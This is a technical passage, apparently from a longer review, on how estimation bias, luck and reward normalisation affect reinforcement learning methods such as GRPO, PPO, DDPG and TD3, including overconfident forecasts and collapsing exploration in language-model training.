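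PPO and GRPO limit this fitting by clipping, which removes the incentive to move a probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. If 20% were a strict limit, the most favourable policy in the five-action example would give each of the two luckiest actions a probability of 0.24 and each of the two unluckiest 0.16. The estimate would then be 0.024 too high on average, about an eighth of the excess without a limit.

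Experiments with these restraints have found small effects. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) compared one, four and eight updates on each batch of 256 attempts. Reusing a batch concentrated the policy slightly on fewer answers, as would be expected from fitting to noise. The largest deviation from the predicted policy was 0.025 with four updates and 0.074 with eight. By comparison, the policies from the study's two main training methods differed by 0.50 to 1.10.

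Reusing a batch can also have the opposite effect. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that extra passes over each batch helped the model learn unlikely correct solutions. The likely solutions reached the clipping limit early, so later passes trained the model on the unlikely ones. The paper describes a single update per batch as typical of standard implementations.

Training on each batch more than once can severely harm a policy if nothing limits how far each update moves it. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested DG, a policy-gradient method without such a limit. On a task that required a small model to copy a sequence in reverse, the final error was 2.0% with one pass over each batch and 48.3% with four. Four passes gave worse results in seven of eight settings.

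*When to Stop Reusing* (2026) traces such failures to the ratio of new to old probabilities, so fitting to luck need not be their main cause. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its weight rises to 100, and a few rare tokens can dominate the update. Clipping doesn't limit these weights when the advantage is negative, so the updates can become large enough to make the model collapse. This numerical instability would occur even if every reward were exact.

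### Groups with mixed results

Some researchers nevertheless describe GRPO's advantages as biased. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the best-developed case, using rewards of 0 or 1. If every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are 0 and the policy doesn't change, so Yang and colleagues examined only the groups with mixed results.

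Take a task that the policy solves 10% of the time, with eight attempts per group. The probability that all eight fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the probability that all succeed is negligible. About 57% of groups are therefore mixed. The average success rate over all groups is 0.1, and the groups in which everything failed contribute nothing to it, so the average within mixed groups must be

$$\frac{0.1 - 0.1^8}{1 - 0.9^8 - 0.1^8} \approx 0.176$$

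The baseline in these groups is about 0.076 higher than the true success rate, so the advantages are about 0.076 too low. The error has the opposite sign for tasks that the policy usually solves. A mixed group of eight has at least one success, so its mean is at least 0.125, and the baseline is always too high for tasks with a success rate below that.

The error averages exactly zero over all groups, as Yang and colleagues state. In the 43% of groups where every attempt fails, the baseline is 0 instead of 0.1, so the advantages are 0.1 too high. In the other 57%, the advantages are on average 0.076 too low. These errors cancel, since 0.43 × 0.1 − 0.57 × 0.076 = 0, apart from rounding.

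The average update also points in the correct direction when only mixed groups are counted. Uniform groups contribute no update, so the average over mixed groups is the overall average divided by the proportion of groups that are mixed, which makes it about 1.76 times as large in this example. A developer who discards uniform groups and samples replacements therefore gives this task more weight relative to easier ones, but doesn't teach the policy to prefer worse answers.

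Yang and colleagues also find that correct answers to hard tasks receive too little credit. In this example, a correct answer gets an average advantage of 0.79, when its true advantage is 0.9. Almost all of the shortfall comes from including each attempt in its own baseline, which multiplies the average advantage by 7/8 for tasks of every difficulty.

Their remedy, HA-DW, adjusts the weight of each advantage according to how difficult the task appears from the model's recent record. With GRPO and a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%, and most other combinations of model and method also improved. Weighting by difficulty can therefore help, but the gains may not come from correcting the estimation error, since giving hard tasks more weight could help even if every advantage were exact.

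The more obvious problem with uniform groups is that they waste computation. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four attempts during a Dr. GRPO run on school mathematics problems, and 69% produced no update. In the same study, doubling the group size to eight raised Dr. GRPO's accuracy from 28.4% to 81.7%.

### When half the groups overestimate

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, argue that advantages are too high in about half of all groups, which sounds closer to maximization bias. A group of eight gives an imprecise estimate of the policy's average reward, and whenever the estimate is too low, every advantage in the group is too high. To check this, they sampled 128 attempts at each of 80 tasks, treated each task's mean reward as the true value, and repeatedly drew groups of eight. The group mean was too low nearly half the time.

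The advantage estimates in the other groups are too low, and the errors average 0, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. They call the error in a particular group a bias, but in the usual statistical sense it is variance. Maximization bias would require the method to favour groups whose estimates are too high, whereas GRPO updates the policy from both kinds. Garg and colleagues argue that overestimates do more harm because they make a policy settle too early on what already works. That would be an effect of noise on learning, and the estimates would still be right on average.

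They also describe a separate problem with graded rewards. They trained a model to judge which of two solutions was correct, with rewards from −2 for a confident mistake to 1 for a confident correct judgement. If a group of attempts averages −1.5, a mistake that earns −1 has an advantage of +0.5 and becomes more probable. In one batch from early in training, 18% of attempts were failures with positive advantages. These advantages can be accurate, because a failed attempt can still be better than the policy's average.

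CoRPO, an alternative to GRPO from Garg and colleagues, uses the group mean as the baseline unless it falls below a fixed threshold for correctness, in which case it uses the threshold. Taking the higher of a fixed number and a noisy estimate raises the baseline on average, so CoRPO does have a maximization bias, which makes the advantages too low. Garg and colleagues introduce this pessimism on purpose. A model trained with CoRPO to judge code found the right judgement for 90.1% of mathematics problems in at least one of 16 tries, compared with 88.8% for GRPO. It did slightly worse than GRPO on code, so the evidence for a general benefit is modest.

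### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation has larger effects. With rewards of 0 and 1, it gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a lone correct answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, while a correct answer in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Without the division, the figures would be 0.94 and 0.5. According to the paper, a lone correct answer may be a lucky guess, which gets the same boost as sound reasoning.

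For tasks of this kind, the division changes how much each task counts but not the direction of its average update. If attempts succeed or fail independently, every success has the same positive average advantage, and every failure has the same negative one. The average update is therefore a positive multiple of the gradient of the success rate *p*. In large groups the multiple is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which makes very hard and very easy tasks count for more. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof by Davis and Recht that this weighting makes GRPO maximize an arcsine function of the success rate, which increases with that rate.

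An agent that repairs programs and receives a reward of 1 or 0 from reliable tests fits this description. A forecasting agent does not, because its rewards are graded and all the attempts in a group are scored against the same uncertain outcome.

### Overconfident forecasts

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of an event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. This reward is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true probability. A model that learns correctly should therefore become well calibrated, so that events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

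Their synthetic experiment used 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. For each category, a minimal model learned how often to give each of 99 possible answers, from 0.01 to 0.99. The second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, and data from a large biological study in which researchers had used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to reduce the activity of individual genes in cells. The model had to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in other genes. The test questions involved genes whose reduction it had not seen in training.

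Bereket and Leskovec measured calibration error by sorting forecasts into ten bands and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each band.

| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
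| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

Training with GRPO made forecasts far too extreme in both experiments. In the synthetic one, the model learned to forecast 0.99 for every category whose true probability was above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below. Accuracy hardly changed, because it depended only on which side of 0.5 a forecast fell. The model also became worse at ranking outcomes by likelihood, since its forecasts no longer distinguished a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

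Batch reuse can't explain the overconfidence in the synthetic experiment. With ten updates per batch instead of one, GRPO's calibration error stayed at 0.239, and the errors of the other three methods rose by at most 0.003.

The CRISPR result may look worse than what a developer would see in practice because of when Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO. They evaluated each of the other methods at the point in training where it did best on validation questions. For consistency, they evaluated GRPO at the same point, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. Stopping early might have avoided some of the overconfidence, but the synthetic result shows that the problem would return if training continued.

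This happens because the divisor, the standard deviation of the rewards, depends on the outcome. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 0.7. If the event happens, the rewards are logarithms of numbers near 0.7 and lie close together. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are logarithms of numbers near 0.3, where the logarithm is steeper, so they are more spread out. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore enlarges the advantage of a bold forecast when the event happens and shrinks the penalty when it doesn't.

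For large groups, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability that the divided rewards encourage the model to report. If the event has a true probability *q*, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the rewards when it does and doesn't happen, the new target is

$$\tilde{q} = \frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1 + (1-q)/\sigma_0}$$

This leaves out a small constant that GRPO adds to the divisor. When the forecasts are close to *x*, the ratio of $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$ is approximately *x*/(1 − *x*). If the true probability is 0.7 and the forecasts are near 0.7, the target is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, so the model raises its forecasts. Once they reach 0.84, the target is about 0.93. The target stays above the forecasts until they reach the highest answer available, as in the synthetic experiment. If the true probability is 0.3, the forecasts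 fall towards 0 in the same way.

Ye and colleagues found the same problem in an agent. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search news articles and forecast real events from a prediction market, many with more than two possible outcomes. They compared training with and without the division under two scoring rules. Under both rules, the division made the forecasts progressively worse, though the agent picked the most likely outcome about as often as before. The forecasts became too extreme in these runs. The formula implies that with several outcomes the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

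This overconfidence differs from maximization bias in cause, direction and remedy. GRPO doesn't select the highest of several estimates here, and the error remains even when the group is large enough to make random noise in its statistics negligible. The error makes low probabilities lower as well as high ones higher, whereas maximization bias raises the estimated value of whichever option the system selects. Removing the division corrects the error, but a second, independent set of estimates would not, because it would have the same outcome-dependent divisor.

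The direction of the exaggeration matters in the dispute described at the start, where two parties contest 100 and a fight costs each of them 15. Suppose both agents know that one side has a 70% chance of winning. Exaggerating their forecasts to 99% and 1% would not cause a fight, because the second agent would be too pessimistic and accept very little. But if the agents have different information, each might reasonably put its own chance at 60%. Each then expects 45 from fighting, so they can still settle. If training has pushed both forecasts to 99%, each expects 84, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. GRPO could lead an agent to overrate its prospects without any maximization bias, but only if training rewarded probability forecasts in this way and the habit carried over to the agent's own disputes.

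## How lucky and unlucky early results shape a policy

A single policy-gradient update can be right on average, but it also changes which actions the system tries next, so early results affect which later results the system collects. Even a policy that stores no action values can end up favouring a worse action, as if it had overestimated that action's value. It can also abandon a good action after a few failures.

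### Committal behaviour

Chung, Thomas and colleagues studied this problem in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) using bandits, which are tasks with a single decision and a few possible actions. In their simplest bandit, one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, so a rare action gets a larger update when sampled. They set the baseline at −1. Both rewards exceed −1, so every update makes the sampled action more probable, even when its reward is 0. Chung and colleagues call this *committal behaviour*.

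Suppose the two actions each start with a probability of 50% and the step size is 0.5. If the system draws the worse action first, the probability of the better one falls to 27%. A second draw of the worse action lowers it to 16%, and a third to 9%. The chance that the system never draws the better action is about 24%. Chung and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each of three step sizes, and the share of runs that settled on the worse action rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

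The rewards in this bandit contain no noise, so no observed reward is higher than the action's true value, and luck affects only which action the system draws.

A baseline of −1 is a strange choice, and any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented the failure. But Chung and colleagues proved that a more sensible baseline, the one that minimizes the variance of the updates, can fail too. Their second bandit has three actions that pay 1, 0.7 and 0, and the best action starts with a probability of about 0.6%. The minimum-variance baseline can lie below 0.7, in which case each draw of the 0.7 action makes that action more probable, and the policy has some chance of settling on it permanently. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 makes the best action more probable at every step, whichever action the system draws, and always leads to the best action, although its updates are noisier.

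Chung and colleagues found similar behaviour in a task with many steps, where a simulated agent moved through four rooms on a 10 × 10 grid. Two nearby rooms held goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room held one worth 1. They calculated the exact action values for every update, so the updates had no estimation error. The policy narrowed faster and tended to get stuck with lower baselines. With one low baseline, it couldn't reach any goal within the time limit.

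### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this idea into a measurable quantity. Imagine that the system draws the same action *a* at every step, and let $\pi_t(a)$ be the action's probability after *t* steps. The *committal rate* of the method on that action is

$$\kappa(a) = \sup\left\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\; t^{\alpha}\left[1-\pi_t(a)\right] < \infty\right\}$$

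The rate measures how quickly the probability of doing anything else falls toward zero. A rate of 2 means that this probability shrinks about as fast as 1/*t*².

The critical rate is 1. If the probability of trying another action at step *t* is 1/(*t* + 1)², a rate of 2, the chance of never trying one is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on, which comes to 1/2. If the probability is 1/(*t* + 1), a rate of 1, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which falls to 0, so the system is certain to try another action eventually.

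Mei and colleagues proved that a method is certain to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every worse action. The natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate, so it can fail. The ordinary policy gradient has a rate of 1, and the probability that its policy is worse than the best one by more than any given margin falls to 0 over time. A low rate is not enough, since a method that never changes the policy has a rate of 0. These proofs assume that each action gives the same reward every time it is taken.

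Under certain conditions, a method that commits to some worse action as quickly as to the best one cannot both be guaranteed to find the best action and converge faster than 1/*t*. Mei and colleagues suggest that this trade-off explains why PPO, which they describe as based on the natural policy gradient, gives different results from different random starting points. This explanation extrapolates from their proofs, which do not cover PPO's clipping or learned baseline.

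*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the natural policy gradient, with the true state value as its baseline and a suitable step size, reaches the best action with certainty even if the rewards are noisy. When the policy takes one action almost every time, the state value is almost equal to that action's reward. The action's advantage is then close to 0, so drawing it again hardly changes the policy, which brings the committal rate down to 1.

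GRPO's group mean similarly slows policy changes, because a group with uniform rewards produces no update. However, the proof requires the true state value, and the paper leaves the case of estimated baselines open.

Convergence can also take too long to be useful, even when it is certain. In one simulation from the same paper, the best of 20 actions was worth about 0.97 and the second best about 0.95, with very noisy rewards. The policy started with an 88% probability of choosing the second-best action and needed about 8 million updates to move away from it.

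### Loss of exploration in language models

Researchers who train language models usually track this narrowing with *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 if the model always picks the same token. In many training runs, entropy falls rapidly and performance then plateaus, a pattern researchers call entropy collapse.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains how GRPO can cause such narrowing. GRPO gives every correct answer in a group the same advantage. If the model produces one correct answer 30% of the time and another 10% of the time, GRPO reinforces the first three times as often, so the gap tends to widen. A rare answer may then drop out of training, because an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about 1.6% of groups of 16 samples.

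They checked this with a small artificial policy that had three correct outputs. Even when all outputs started equally probable, GRPO amplified whichever correct one happened to appear more often, until it dominated. This is the closest parallel to committal behaviour in a method that developers use to train language models. But the correct outputs were equally good, so the policy lost variety but no reward. The lost variety would matter if the favoured output later stopped working.

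Lochab and colleagues also tested a version of GRPO that favours under-represented correct answers, using language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On one set of competition problems, it raised the share solved at least once in 64 tries by up to 10 percentage points.

It is less clear whether low entropy itself holds performance back. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes two preliminary runs with different entropy bonuses. The larger bonus prevented collapse more effectively and gave better test results. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO and added an entropy bonus for the first 500 steps in two of three runs. Entropy rose, but after another 500 steps without the bonus, those runs performed no better than the run that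 never had it.

In this test, a temporary rise in entropy brought no lasting benefit, though a permanent bonus might still help. But Jia and colleagues also improved performance without raising entropy, by giving each prompt a fixed total reward and dividing it among the correct attempts. Each success therefore counts for less as the prompt becomes easier. Scores rose by up to 12.5 percentage points on one mathematics benchmark, while entropy often fell, so they treat entropy as a symptom of convergence and not necessarily its cause.

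For agents, the evidence comes mostly from observing training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes one search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. Dupty and Guo (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, describe agents that confidently repeat invalid commands or get stuck in loops. They attribute this to a poor grasp of how the environment works, a different cause from early luck.

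Long tasks magnify small changes in a policy. An agent that takes its most likely option 90% of the time at each of 30 turns will do so at every turn in about 4% of attempts. At 97% per turn, the figure is about 40%. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, reports the same kind of magnification. Its method treats a fall in entropy as a collapse only if the fall is sustained and rewards have stopped improving, since a policy should become more certain as it learns what works. After a collapse, training returns to an earlier copy of the model and resumes with a stronger entropy bonus.

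Narrowing may also affect how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and finds that more severe collapse correlates with worse calibration, though a third factor could be causing both.

These studies show that policy-gradient training can narrow a language model's behaviour. They give much less evidence that early luck leads the model to favour worse actions as its behaviour narrows. To show that, an experimenter would have to change the early results while keeping the true values of the actions the same.

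### The hot stove effect

Early bad luck can also turn an agent away from an action, as when the agent in the failing-program example stops trying to patch. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the *hot stove effect* in a 2001 paper on learning in organizations. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose a gamble pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true value is 0. A learner tries it once and tries it again only after a win.

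| First result | Second result | Probability | Average on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | None | 1/2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 1/4 | +1 |

The expected average is 1/2 × (−1) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = −0.25. Each draw is fair, but a second draw follows only a lucky first result, so it can lower an average of 1 but never raise an average of −1. If many learners pooled all their draws with equal weight, the pooled average would tend to 0. The bias comes from giving a record of one draw the same weight as a record of two.

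Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, under two general conditions, each option's expected average at any fixed time is no higher than its true value. It is strictly lower if the number of times the option is tried depends on its own results. The first condition is that a higher average for an option never makes the learner less likely to choose it. The second is that when the learner passes over an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it picks.

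Even the best option therefore tends to look worse than it is. Suppose a learner in the failing-program example tries patching and rewriting once each, then gives a third trial to whichever did better, or to patching if they tie. The formulas from Nie and colleagues give an expected average of 0.576 for patching, below its true value of 0.6, and 0.168 for rewriting, below its true value of 0.2.

More exploration reduces the problem. Nie and colleagues simulated a choice among three options with two learners, one that always chose the option with the highest average and one that added an exploration bonus. With the bonus, the bias in the learner's estimate of the best option's value soon approached 0. The learner without the bonus sometimes abandoned the best option after bad results, so its bias levelled off below 0.

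### How choosing and stopping reverse the sign

The theorem from Nie and colleagues applies when the option and the time are both fixed in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, distinguished three ways that results can bias an average. Sampling an option more after good results biases its average down. Stopping the experiment sooner after good results biases the average up, as does choosing to report an option because its results were good.

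For sampling and stopping, they give an exact formula for the bias in an option's average $\hat\mu$ after *N* trials:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

In the gamble above, the average number of trials is 1.5 and the covariance between the average and the number of trials is 0.375, so the bias is −0.375/1.5 = −0.25. The covariance is positive because lucky records are longer. Stopping after a success makes lucky records shorter, so the covariance becomes negative and the bias positive. If a learner tests an action that works 20% of the time and stops at the first success, the success rate it records will average about 40%.

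Selecting the higher of two records can produce an overestimate even when each record is too low on average. Suppose the learner has two independent gambles like the one above and again retries each only after a win. Each record averages −0.25. The higher of the two is −1 with probability 4/16, 0 with probability 5/16 and +1 with probability 7/16, so it averages about +0.19, although the true value of each gamble is 0.

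The maximum in Q-learning is a choice of this kind, so it can produce inflated targets even from estimates that are individually too low. But whether the combined effect is upward or downward depends on the method. Shin and colleagues proved that the winning option's average is never biased downward in lil'UCB, an algorithm that samples, stops and chooses according to its results.

### Which way a policy errs

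A policy-gradient method without a critic keeps no running average for each action, so the theorems about averages do not apply to it directly. Its policy can still come to choose one action too often, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, it then chooses another too rarely. A single update can cause both errors. Suppose a group contains one attempt at patching and one at rewriting. With probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, patching fails and rewriting succeeds, and the update then moves the policy towards rewriting and away from patching.

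In the dispute over 100, it matters whether early results are lucky or unlucky. A fight reduces each side's payoff by 15, so at even odds it is worth 35 on average. Suppose the other side always offers 30, and an agent fights once, then takes whichever option has the better average so far. Half of such agents lose their first fight, record −15, and accept 30 from then on, although fighting would earn them more on average.

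If the offer were 40, settling would be better. An agent that won its first fight would record 85 and fight again, but further fights would tend to pull its average down towards 35. A learner that compares averages corrects an overestimate of fighting more easily than an underestimate, so it leans towards settling. A strongly committal policy gradient doesn't lean this way, because it can get stuck on whichever choice it happens to make first.

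Early luck therefore gives no general reason to expect agents that fight too often. It can cause persistence, one of the four components of maximization bias, without any inflation, so evaluating the chosen action with a second set of estimates would not fix the persistence, but continued exploration would. Chung and colleagues proved that, in bandits, the natural policy gradient approaches the best action with any bounded baseline if the system keeps sampling every action often enough and corrects the updates for the altered sampling.

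## Learned critics in policy-gradient training

The policy-gradient methods in the last two sections learn from observed returns. Methods that also learn from a critic's estimates are more exposed to maximization bias. Researchers have proved that some of these methods overestimate returns, and have measured the overestimation on simulated robot tasks. PPO also uses a critic but meets only some of the proof's conditions.

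### Overestimation without an explicit maximum

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, studied systems that train a policy and a critic together. Their main example was DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), a method for controlling simulated robots. Each action is a set of numbers, such as the force at each joint, so the system cannot list every action and pick the best. Instead, DDPG's policy produces one action for each state, and its critic estimates that action's value. Training changes the action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate most steeply.

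The proof compares two small steps of equal length from the same starting policy. One step follows the critic's estimates and leads to a policy $\pi_{\text{critic}}$. The other follows the true values, which nobody knows in practice, and leads to $\pi_{\text{true}}$. Write $\hat{Q}$ for the average estimated value of a policy's actions and $Q$ for their average true value. Then

$$\hat{Q}(\pi_{\text{critic}}) \;\geq\; \hat{Q}(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\geq\; Q(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\geq\; Q(\pi_{\text{critic}})$$

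The left inequality holds because a small step that follows the critic raises the critic's estimate at least as much as any other small step of the same length. The right inequality holds for the same reason, with true values in place of estimates. The middle inequality is an assumption that the critic does not underestimate $\pi_{\text{true}}$ on average. So the critic's estimate for the policy it has trained is at least as high as that policy's true value.

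For example, suppose $\pi_{\text{true}}$ has a true value of 0.60 and the critic estimates it correctly. Following the critic might lead to a policy that the critic estimates at 0.63 but whose true value is 0.57, an overestimate of 0.06.

The proof requires steps small enough for the gradient to be reliable. If the two steps differ in length, it also requires the stricter assumption that the critic is right on average for every policy on the way to $\pi_{\text{true}}$. The proof does not establish how large the excess will be, and an exact critic would have none. But Fujimoto and colleagues warn that a small excess can grow over many updates, because a critic that overrates an action trains the policy to take it.

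"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" trains DDPG on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, to test whether the critic overestimates returns in practice. It compares the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were clearly too high on both robots.

Another experiment suggests that the interaction between policy and critic causes much of the trouble. DDPG, like DQN, calculates its training targets with older copies of its networks. When Fujimoto and colleagues kept the policy fixed, the critic's estimates settled at similar values however quickly the copies changed. When the policy also learned from the critic, the estimates diverged if the copies changed quickly.

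The effect can also occur with stochastic policies, which sample their actions. Cetin and Celiktutan (2023), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly explain that training moves the policy towards actions with high estimated values, including actions that the critic overestimates. They measured the error in variants of Soft Actor-Critic, which trains a stochastic policy, and found that it varied between tasks, stages of training and even runs that differed only in their random seed.

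### The minimum of two critics

Using the older copy of the network as a second estimator, as Double DQN does, did little to reduce overestimation in DDPG because the policy changes slowly and the current and older critics remain too similar. Training two separate policies and critics, as in the original Double Q-learning, worked better but left some overestimation. The two critics' errors were not independent because they learned from the same stored experience and supplied each other's targets.

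Fujimoto and colleagues therefore used the lower of two critics' estimates in the training target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i\left(s', \pi(s')\right)$$

Their method, TD3, also updates the policy less often than the critics, so the critics' errors can shrink first. It adds a little noise to the next action when calculating the target, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit a narrow peak in the estimates. The table gives the average return over ten runs, with and without the minimum.

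| Simulated robot | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

In the full TD3 algorithm, taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates made a large difference on three robots but little on HalfCheetah. When Fujimoto and colleagues added the minimum to DDPG without TD3's other changes, the return rose from 564 to 3,819 on Ant but fell from 8,401 to 6,470 on HalfCheetah. Reducing overestimation therefore does not always improve the policy, as was also true on Atari.

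The minimum can also make estimates too low. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, calculated its effect for two critics with normally distributed errors. If each critic is too high by ε on average, its errors have a standard deviation of σ, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of ρ, the average error of the lower estimate is

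$$\varepsilon - 0.564\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If two critics each overestimate by ε = 0.1 on average, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ = 0.3, taking the lower of their two estimates gives an average error of −0.07 when the noise is independent. When the noise has a correlation of 0.9, the average error is +0.05, so half of the overestimate remains. In tests of TD3 on simulated control tasks, the estimates began too high and later fell below the true values.

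Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates to overestimates because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors tend not to spread. But Saglam and colleagues point out that the policy may then avoid a good action for a long time. This is the hot stove effect again, caused by a low estimate instead of an unlucky result.

### How a critic's errors enter PPO

The training targets for PPO's critic contain no maximum, and the critic takes only the state as input. The policy therefore cannot raise the critic's estimate directly by adjusting its action, as DDPG's policy does.

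The critic's estimates can still influence which actions the policy prefers. When a language model writes a token, the next state is the existing text plus that token, so the critic's estimate for the next state is also an estimate of the value of choosing that token. A policy update that uses this estimate can favour tokens that lead to states whose value the critic overestimates.

How much it does so depends on *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), the usual way of calculating advantages in PPO. With *D* actions left in the attempt, including the current one, the estimated advantage is

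$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{D-1} (\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

Each δ is the reward for one action plus the change in the critic's estimate, with the later estimate discounted by γ. The estimate after the last action is 0. The developer chooses λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage depends only on the immediate reward and the estimates before and after the action. If λ and γ are both 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the observed return minus $\hat{V}(s_t)$.

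Write $e_t$ for the critic's error, $\hat{V}(s_t) - V(s_t)$. Developers usually set γ to 1 for language models, and the errors then contribute

$$-\,e_t \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{D-1}\lambda^{k-1}\,e_{t+k}$$

to the estimated advantage. The term $-e_t$ is an error in the baseline, so it only adds noise. The sum contains errors for the states that the action leads to, so it can make one action look better than another. At λ = 1 the factor in front of the sum is 0, and these errors disappear.

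In a long text, however, a λ slightly below 1 is very different from 1. With λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens left, the later estimates have a total weight of more than 99%, and the observed result has a weight of about 0.6%. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adjusting λ to the length of the attempt, *H*:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

The tested values of α, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, give the observed result of a long attempt a weight of about 0.005%, 14% and 51%, respectively, in the first token's advantage. With a low α, the advantage therefore depends heavily on the critic.

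PPO's clipping encourages the small steps that the proof requires. The proof also assumes that updates follow the critic, which is only partly true when λ is below 1, because the update combines the critic's estimates with observed rewards. At λ = 1 the assumption fails completely, and taking the minimum of two critics would only lower the baseline, which doesn't change the average update.

### Two states with opposite errors

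Suppose a decision leads to one of two states, A or B. Both are truly worth 0.5, but the critic's estimate is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The policy chooses each half the time, and the critic's estimate before the decision is 0.5, which is correct.

At λ = 0, the estimated advantage is +0.1 for choosing A and −0.1 for choosing B. Suppose the update raises the probability of A to 70%. The critic has not changed, but its average error on the states that the policy reaches has risen:

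$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times (-0.1) = 0 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times (-0.1) = 0.04$$

The policy now reaches overrated states more often, although no step of the calculation took a maximum. If the critic never changed, further updates would make the policy choose A every time, and the average error would reach 0.1, the same overestimate Q-learning would get by taking the higher of 0.6 and 0.4. A bootstrapped policy gradient can therefore gradually produce the same bias if the critic's errors last long enough.

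In PPO, the critic keeps learning from new attempts. Those that pass through A return 0.5 on average, so training on them lowers the estimate for A to 0.5. The estimate for B rises to 0.5 more slowly, because fewer attempts now reach B. Actual returns provide a weaker check on DDPG's critic, because its targets rely on its own estimates for later steps and much of its data comes from older policies.

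At λ = 1, the policy update uses the observed return. The average advantage of each choice is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the errors do not push the policy toward A. For λ between 0 and 1, the result depends on how long the errors last. If the attempt ends one action after A or B, λ = 0.95 gives A an average advantage of only 0.005. If the same error continues through the next 99 tokens, A's average advantage is 0.099, almost the same as at λ = 0.

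The critic's own training target also has a λ, which the developer can set separately. If the critic learns entirely from its estimates for the next state, then once the policy chooses A 70% of the time, the average target for the state before the decision is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The true value is 0.5, so the error propagates to the earlier state. If the critic learns from full returns instead, the target averages 0.5.

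| λ for the policy | λ for the critic | Effect of the critic's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | They make policy updates noisier |
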